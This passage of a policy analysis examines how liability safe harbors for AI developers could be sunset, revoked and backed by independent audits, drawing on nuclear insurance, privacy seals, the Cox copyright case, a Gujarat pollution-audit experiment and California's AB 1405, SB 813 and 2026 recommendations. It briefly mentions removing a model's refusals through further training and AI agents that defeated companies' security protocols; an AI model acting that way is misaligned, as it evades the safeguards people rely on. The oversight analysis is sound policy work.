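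The deadlines did give Congress a reason to improve the terms. In the 1960s it made nuclear companies give up some of their legal defenses in the most serious accidents. In 1975 it began replacing the government's money with payments that all reactor owners would make after an accident at any reactor. The sum available to victims has since grown to more than $16 billion. If an AI safe harbor had an expiry date, legislators could likewise demand better tests or compulsory insurance as a condition of renewal.

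But Congress never removed the limit on liability, and the extensions grew longer. The 2005 extension lasted 20 years, and the 2024 extension added 40. This record suggests that an industry that has planned around a protection will usually manage to keep it. It doesn't prove capture, because Congress may have concluded that a large guaranteed fund served victims better than lawsuits against a bankrupt power company.

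Congress twice let the Price-Anderson Act lapse for more than a year, in 1987 and again at the end of 2003. Reactors that already had licenses stayed covered both times. Only new reactors would have lacked coverage, and power companies were ordering hardly any, so the lapses put little pressure on the industry.

An AI safe harbor that expired on the same terms would keep protecting every model published before the expiry date. That protection could last longer than a reactor's, because reactors eventually close but model weights can circulate for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Developers would also have a reason to publish their weights just before the expiry date, even if they had not finished testing. To avoid this, legislators would have to end protection for injuries that occur after that date, including those that older models cause.

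That version would be worth much less to developers. If a harbor lasted five years and Alder published a model in the fourth, Alder would have one year of protection for weights that people might use for decades. Legal certainty is the best argument for a harbor, and a strict sunset clause gives up much of that certainty. Legislators could soften the effect by deciding on renewal a year or two early, so developers would know the rules before they published.

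### Aristotle and the children's privacy program

Certifiers rarely lose their authority. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts how websites and apps collect information from children under 13. A company that follows the guidelines of a private program approved by the Federal Trade Commission counts as complying with the agency's rule under the Act. Aristotle International ran one of these programs from 2012.

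In 2021 the FTC's staff warned Aristotle that it might not have monitored its member companies properly and could lose its approval. Aristotle withdrew, and that August the FTC removed it from the list of approved programs. This was apparently the first removal since the system began two decades earlier.

The case shows that a credible threat can work without a long formal proceeding. It was easy in one respect, because Aristotle's members could move to one of several other approved programs. If Fathom had been California's only certifier, removing it would have left every certified developer without a replacement.

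Only one program lost its approval in two decades, but the FTC's treatment of TRUSTe suggests that the others were not all doing their jobs. In 2014 the agency alleged that TRUSTe, which also ran an approved children's program, had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised on companies displaying its privacy seals. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and stayed on the approved list. The settlement punished TRUSTe without disrupting its clients, an option that the first version of SB 813 would not have given California's attorney general.

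Parents can't sue under the children's privacy law, so they could not use it to expose a careless program in court and had to rely on the FTC to notice the problem.

### Cox and the copyright safe harbor

A court can also end protection without waiting for an agency. American copyright law shields internet providers from damages for their customers' piracy only if they meet several conditions, including that they adopt and reasonably implement a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances.

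Cox Communications, a large cable company, had such a policy. When the music company BMG sued it, internal emails showed that employees had cut off repeat infringers and then routinely reconnected them, partly to keep their monthly fees. Later the company largely stopped cutting them off. In *BMG Rights Management v. Cox Communications* (2018), a federal appeals court held that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy and could not use the safe harbor.

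The court checked whether Cox followed its written policy, which the judges in the employment discrimination studies often failed to do with employers' policies. The statute helped by requiring Cox to implement its policy as well as adopt it. BMG also had the money to pursue the case and the right to demand Cox's emails. An agency that relied on annual reports from Cox might never have learned about the reconnected customers.

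Losing the safe harbor did not make Cox liable. The same appeals court threw out BMG's $25 million verdict because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong test for liability. In a separate case, a jury ordered Cox to pay Sony and other record companies $1 billion in 2019. An appeals court overturned the damages in 2024, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox on liability too. It held that a provider is not liable for copyright infringement merely because it keeps serving customers it knows are infringing. The provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement, which it would show by, for example, encouraging customers to infringe.

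After that ruling, an internet provider has much less to fear from losing the safe harbor, and so less reason to meet its conditions. The threat of revocation deters a company only to the extent that the company would be liable without protection. Negligence law does not require the same kind of intent, so the decision does not settle Alder's case. But if courts decided that AI developers are rarely liable for strangers' misuse of their models, revoking Alder's certificate would change little.

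### Why revocation is rare, and when courts do it better

An agency that revokes a certifier's authority has to admit that it approved the wrong organization, may face an appeal, and disrupts clients that did nothing wrong. If it does nothing, the people who might be hurt later don't complain, because they don't know who they are. Certifiers face similar pressure not to decertify individual models, because doing so loses them a client and casts doubt on their own earlier tests. Much of the evidence needed for revocation also comes from the organization under investigation.

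A court avoids several of these problems. The plaintiff has already been injured and wants compensation, so she has a reason to look for evidence that an agency lacks. She can demand internal documents once her case gets far enough. A ruling against Alder takes away only Alder's protection, and only in her case, so the judge doesn't have to worry about closing a certifier that other companies rely on.

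Courts are therefore better at judging whether one company did what it claimed, when the evidence is in its own records, as with Alder's ignored memo and Cox's emails. Agencies are better suited to cases where a new technique has made a whole class of models more dangerous and nobody has been hurt yet. A court can't act on a research paper published in month nine. It also can't help a victim when nobody can identify the open-weight model that caused the harm, but a certifier could test a downloaded copy of that model and revoke its certificate.

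Legislators can use both agency revocation and court rulings, provided that the statute doesn't make one wait for the other. Michigan's fraud exception was of little use to patients in federal courts that required the FDA to find the fraud first. An AI safe harbor could let an agency end protection for later injuries, and separately let a judge decide that a developer had never met the conditions, even if its certificate was still in force. Developers would lose some certainty, because a certificate alone would no longer guarantee that they could avoid a trial.

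## Audited conditions

An agency deciding whether to revoke a certificate needs evidence, and so does a judge deciding whether a developer met its conditions. An audit adds an outsider's account to the developer's own reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's new law on AI auditors, argued in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that nobody should expect the industry to "grade its own homework".

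California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, still relies mainly on self-reporting. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a bargain in which companies, with most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims. Outside auditors could do much of that verification, but how much they learn depends on what the company lets them see.

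### What an auditor can check

An auditor can check a developer's documents, its procedures or the model itself.

| What the auditor checks | Access needed | Which premise it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The safety report and the test records behind it | Box-checking, but only where the report is incomplete or false |
| Procedures | Staff interviews, internal messages and records of release decisions | Box-checking, including tests that nobody acted on |
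| The model | The model itself, permission to train it further, and enough computing power | Tests at release that miss later capabilities, if the auditor repeats the tests |

An audit of documents would probably have cleared Alder in the ransomware case, because Alder had run its tests and published the results. An audit of procedures could have found the engineer's memo if the auditor could read internal messages. An auditor who tested the model would not have needed the memo, since a few hours of further training would have shown how easily the refusals could be removed.

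An auditor's tests also give only a lower bound on what a model can do. But an outside tester has less reason than the developer to want a low score on a hacking test, unless the developer is paying for it.

The risk of capture therefore depends mostly on who chooses and pays the auditor. Audits alone do not address the fourth premise, that protection removes developers' reason to do more than the conditions require.

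### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from a randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they hire and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change that arrangement for some factories and compared them with the rest (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

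The old system already had rules on independence. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

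The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
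- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants still under the old system. The legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded it, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits.

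At the plants with assigned auditors, that share was about 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the difference was not simply a result of those auditors being more honest to begin with. Some false reporting remained. For soot and dust, auditors under the new rules put 39 percent of readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent for the colleges.

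About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. The drop was mostly in water pollution and mostly at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so a plant slightly over it had less reason to clean up.

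The regulator did impose those penalties, and in the year before the experiment it had disconnected the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. An honest audit would probably have had less effect if nobody had acted on it.

### Why the four changes worked together

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped just as the bonus began, but the researchers had no randomly chosen group without the bonus for comparison. They also argue that some of the changes would do little alone.

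Suppose a developer, Alder, will give its auditor $2 million in future business but will leave if the auditor writes a harsh report, even an accurate one. The state rechecks one audit in five and revokes the license of any auditor it catches lying. If the license is worth $8 million, lying costs the auditor an expected $1.6 million and saves it $2 million, so it lies. If the state assigns auditors instead, a harsh report no longer loses the auditor any business, and the same rechecks are enough to keep it honest.

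AI audits would be harder to police through rechecks. Two laboratories measuring emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two teams testing a model for hacking ability may get very different ones because one team is better at it. If a recheck finds a dangerous capability the auditor missed, the auditor could have been dishonest, careless or less inventive. A bonus for matching the second team's results would still encourage thorough testing, but revoking an auditor's license over a single miss would often be unfair.

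There would also be far fewer audits. A state with ten large developers might have ten or twenty a year, so rechecking a 20 percent sample would catch very little, but the state could recheck all of them.

### TRUSTe's privacy seals

Lax certification can attract the applicants that least deserve trust, as happened with TRUSTe's privacy seals for websites. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman found that the sites TRUSTe certified were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without a seal, a pattern he called adverse selection. If a seal is easy to get, it most benefits sites that visitors would otherwise have reason to avoid.

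For a study first released in 2006, Edelman looked up more than 500,000 popular websites in SiteAdvisor, a service that checked downloads for spyware and entered single-use email addresses in web forms to see whether spam followed. His summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, reports that 5.4 percent of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy. Sites with a rival seal, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, did better. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

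TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both figures could be correct without contradicting Edelman's, because a program can require changes from everyone and still attract worse applicants than average. A fairer criticism is that TRUSTe and Edelman measured different things. TRUSTe's standards concerned informed choice about personal data, and a site could follow its own privacy policy while offering software that SiteAdvisor disliked. Visitors who saw the seal probably didn't make that distinction.

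Edelman's comparison shows which sites signed up for certification, not that certification made any of them worse. In 2014, eight years after his findings, the Federal Trade Commission penalized TRUSTe for missing annual checks. The missed checks suggest that certified sites also got less scrutiny afterward than the seal implied.

A voluntary safe harbor could attract the wrong developers. Suppose a certificate costs $2 million, involves little scrutiny and grants immunity. A careless developer that expects to pay $10 million in damages will buy one, but a careful developer that expects to spend $1 million on lawyers will not. The certificate would then mostly protect careless developers. A demanding audit reverses this because a careless developer must either fail it or spend money on becoming careful.

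### California's rules for auditors

California now has two laws on who may audit AI, AB 1405 and SB 813, signed on the same day. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings. SB 813 adds an optional higher tier, the independent verification organization, for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

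AB 1405 bars an auditor from taking on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. The auditor can't review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company. The audit report must describe the results and the limits of the methods, set out remedies for any deficiencies, and include a signed statement on compliance. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years.

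The last two duties would help an injured person. If Alder's auditor never tried to train away the model's refusals, the auditor should list that omission among the limits in its report, and the dialysis patient's lawyer could still ask for the file years later.

But a "covered" audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A company could pass such an audit of its procedures without letting anybody attack its model. Only the optional verification organizations must be able to assess the risks of the model itself.

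SB 813's payment rules are weaker than Gujarat's reform. The bill's text on GovBuddy lets a verification organization accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but forbids any payment that depends on the result. This stops a developer from paying extra for a pass, but the developer can still hire a different organization the next year, which was the main source of pressure in Gujarat. Market rates also don't guarantee enough money for a proper assessment, since the market rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for the measurements. The word "reasonable" might let the agency object to a price that low.

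Gujarat's old system also limited how long an auditor could keep a client, but Mondaq's account of AB 1405 mentions no such limit. Most of the false reports in Gujarat came from auditors working under written rules much like California's.

### The November 2026 recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom asked for stronger rules nine days after he signed the two laws. His order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), referred to apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products and to AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols. The order moved the publication date for SB 813's criteria from January 2028 to May 1, 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives December 1, 2027 as the deadline for the main work on the auditor registry.

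The order also called for state officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by November 16. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) says the changes might include independent monitors inside AI laboratories and an emergency shutoff like the one in SB 1047.

The recommendations were published in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates to November 16. The governor announced it two days later. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), proposes that the state set baseline safety standards and that companies undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into tests, get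 sufficient access to the models, and give regulators their unredacted findings.

The report also addresses who hires the auditor. It recommends that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they will be asked back. Gillian Hadfield was one of the four outside experts, and her own plan for private regulators would have let companies choose among them.

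| | Gujarat's reform | California law now | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The researchers, at random | The company | Perhaps the state |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a flat rate | The company, whatever the result | The company, with a surcharge for public computing |
| Who checks the auditor | Colleges that repeat 20 percent of readings | The state, if someone alleges a violation | The state, using unredacted findings |

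The surcharge would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Legislators could pay the auditors with a similar surcharge, which would bring California closer to Gujarat's central fund. The larger gap is in the last row. A regulator can see what an auditor did by reading the unredacted findings, but would need a second test of the same model to learn what the auditor missed.

None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. He doesn't mention auditors in his statement as CalMatters quotes it.

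### Whether enough people can do the work

Fathom itself says few organizations could qualify as certifiers. Demand is growing, and CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that dozens of countries also want mandatory AI audits. The independence rules shrink the supply further. Many people who know how to test a frontier model recently worked for a company that builds one, and an organization that helped a developer design its tests can't audit those tests.

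Higher fees would help attract auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the reformed system than the researchers needed, probably because it paid nearly twice the usual price. But those auditors were already certified, and higher fees would not immediately supply people trained to draw dangerous abilities out of a language model.

If demand for audits exceeds supply, companies will probably get more of the audits that are easiest to staff. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as already meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements. Accountants are well suited to checking whether a company followed its procedures, but they would need specialist help to test whether a model can break into a hospital network. A state with few model testers could reserve them for the most capable models and for open-weight releases, where a mistake is hardest to correct, and leave procedural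 checks to accountants.

Random assignment is also less effective when there are only two or three auditors, because each would expect to audit the same developers again. Even so, a developer could no longer punish an auditor by switching to another.

### Auditing without a standard for safety

The colleges in Gujarat could prove an auditor wrong because the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. Nobody has an equivalent limit for model safety. An AB 1405 report must cover, among other things, whether the company followed its own internal safety standards, so an honest auditor could give a good report to a developer with low standards.

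The state could set the standards itself, as the November report proposes, but it would then face the difficulties with safety margins and tamper-resistance tests described in earlier sections. SB 813 also requires the agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and to accept audits that companies have already commissioned for similar purposes. This saves money, but the agency could end up accepting audits that never examined the model, because many existing standards concern management and information security.

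Auditors can avoid much of the problem by reporting facts and leaving the verdict to someone else. A jury can use a finding such as "We removed the refusals in three hours with 500 examples" whether or not anyone has defined a safe model. The objection that no standard exists is therefore strongest against audits that end in a pass, which is the kind immunity would depend on.

### When the weights leave the company

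Continuous auditing suits a model that stays on the developer's servers. The auditor can return each year, inspect the logs and ask why the developer ignored a complaint. Once the developer has published the model's weights, no auditor can inspect the copy on a criminal's laptop, and an emergency shutdown order would stop only the developer's own service.

Published weights make some checks easier. An auditor can compare the released file bit by bit with the one it tested and prove whether the developer swapped in a different version. With a hosted model, customers have to trust that the company is still running the version the auditor tested. The state could also recheck every open-weight audit without the developer's permission, paying for little more than computing and the testers' time.

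These checks come only after the release, so the audit before publication still has to do most of the work.

Legislators could fund later tests by requiring a deposit at release, enough to cover annual retests for several years, and could have the state choose the tester. If a retest found a new danger, the result could be used to warn hospitals and would count against any later claim that nobody had known about it.

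### An audit that counts only as evidence

Treating an audit only as evidence, as SB 813 does, removes much of the reason to corrupt it, because a two-point difference in a danger score would hardly matter to a jury. When immunity depends on staying under a danger threshold of 50 percent, a score of 49 may be worth tens of millions of dollars more than a score of 51. Auditors in Gujarat worked with a similar threshold and falsely reported many pollution readings as just below the legal limit.

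It also raises the share of careful developers among those that volunteer. A careless company gains little from a document that a jury could use as evidence of its carelessness, but it would gain more than any other company from a lax safe harbor.

Careful developers lose certainty, and they can put a dollar figure on that loss. Suppose someone sues a careful developer for $30 million. A trial costs the developer $3 million in legal fees, and the jury has a 20 percent chance of wrongly finding it careless.

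| | Legal fees | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | $3 million | $6 million | $9 million |
| A good audit, as evidence, halves the chance of a wrong verdict | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| Immunity, with early dismissal | $0.5 million | None | $0.5 million |

An audit saves the developer $3 million per lawsuit if it serves only as evidence and $8.5 million if it confers immunity. If the chance of being sued is one in four, those savings are worth about $0.75 million and $2.1 million, so a developer would pay a $1 million audit fee for immunity but not for evidence alone. TechNet's complaint that the later version of SB 813 lacked clear incentives was about this gap. The smallest developers lose the most when an audit is only evidence, because they can least afford a trial.

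If every large developer must have its models tested, as the November report proposes, the state no longer has to offer immunity in exchange for audits. Smaller developers outside that duty would still lack a reason to volunteer, but the public could pay for their audits, which would cost less than having victims give up their claims.

One weakness of SB 813 is that it makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant. Mondaq's briefing describes the phrase as unclear but says it suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A judge could repeat the habit seen in the employment cases and give a company credit for having been audited, whatever the auditor found. Legislators could prevent that by making the findings relevant and telling courts to give no weight to an audit whose report the jury can't see.

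Legislators could also restore some certainty for developers by creating a presumption that covers only facts. If a state-assigned auditor reported that Alder ran 500 tests and retrained the model twice, the court would accept this unless the patient disproved it. The two sides would not need experts to argue over whether the tests took place. The jury would still decide whether a reasonable developer would have published the weights after seeing the results.
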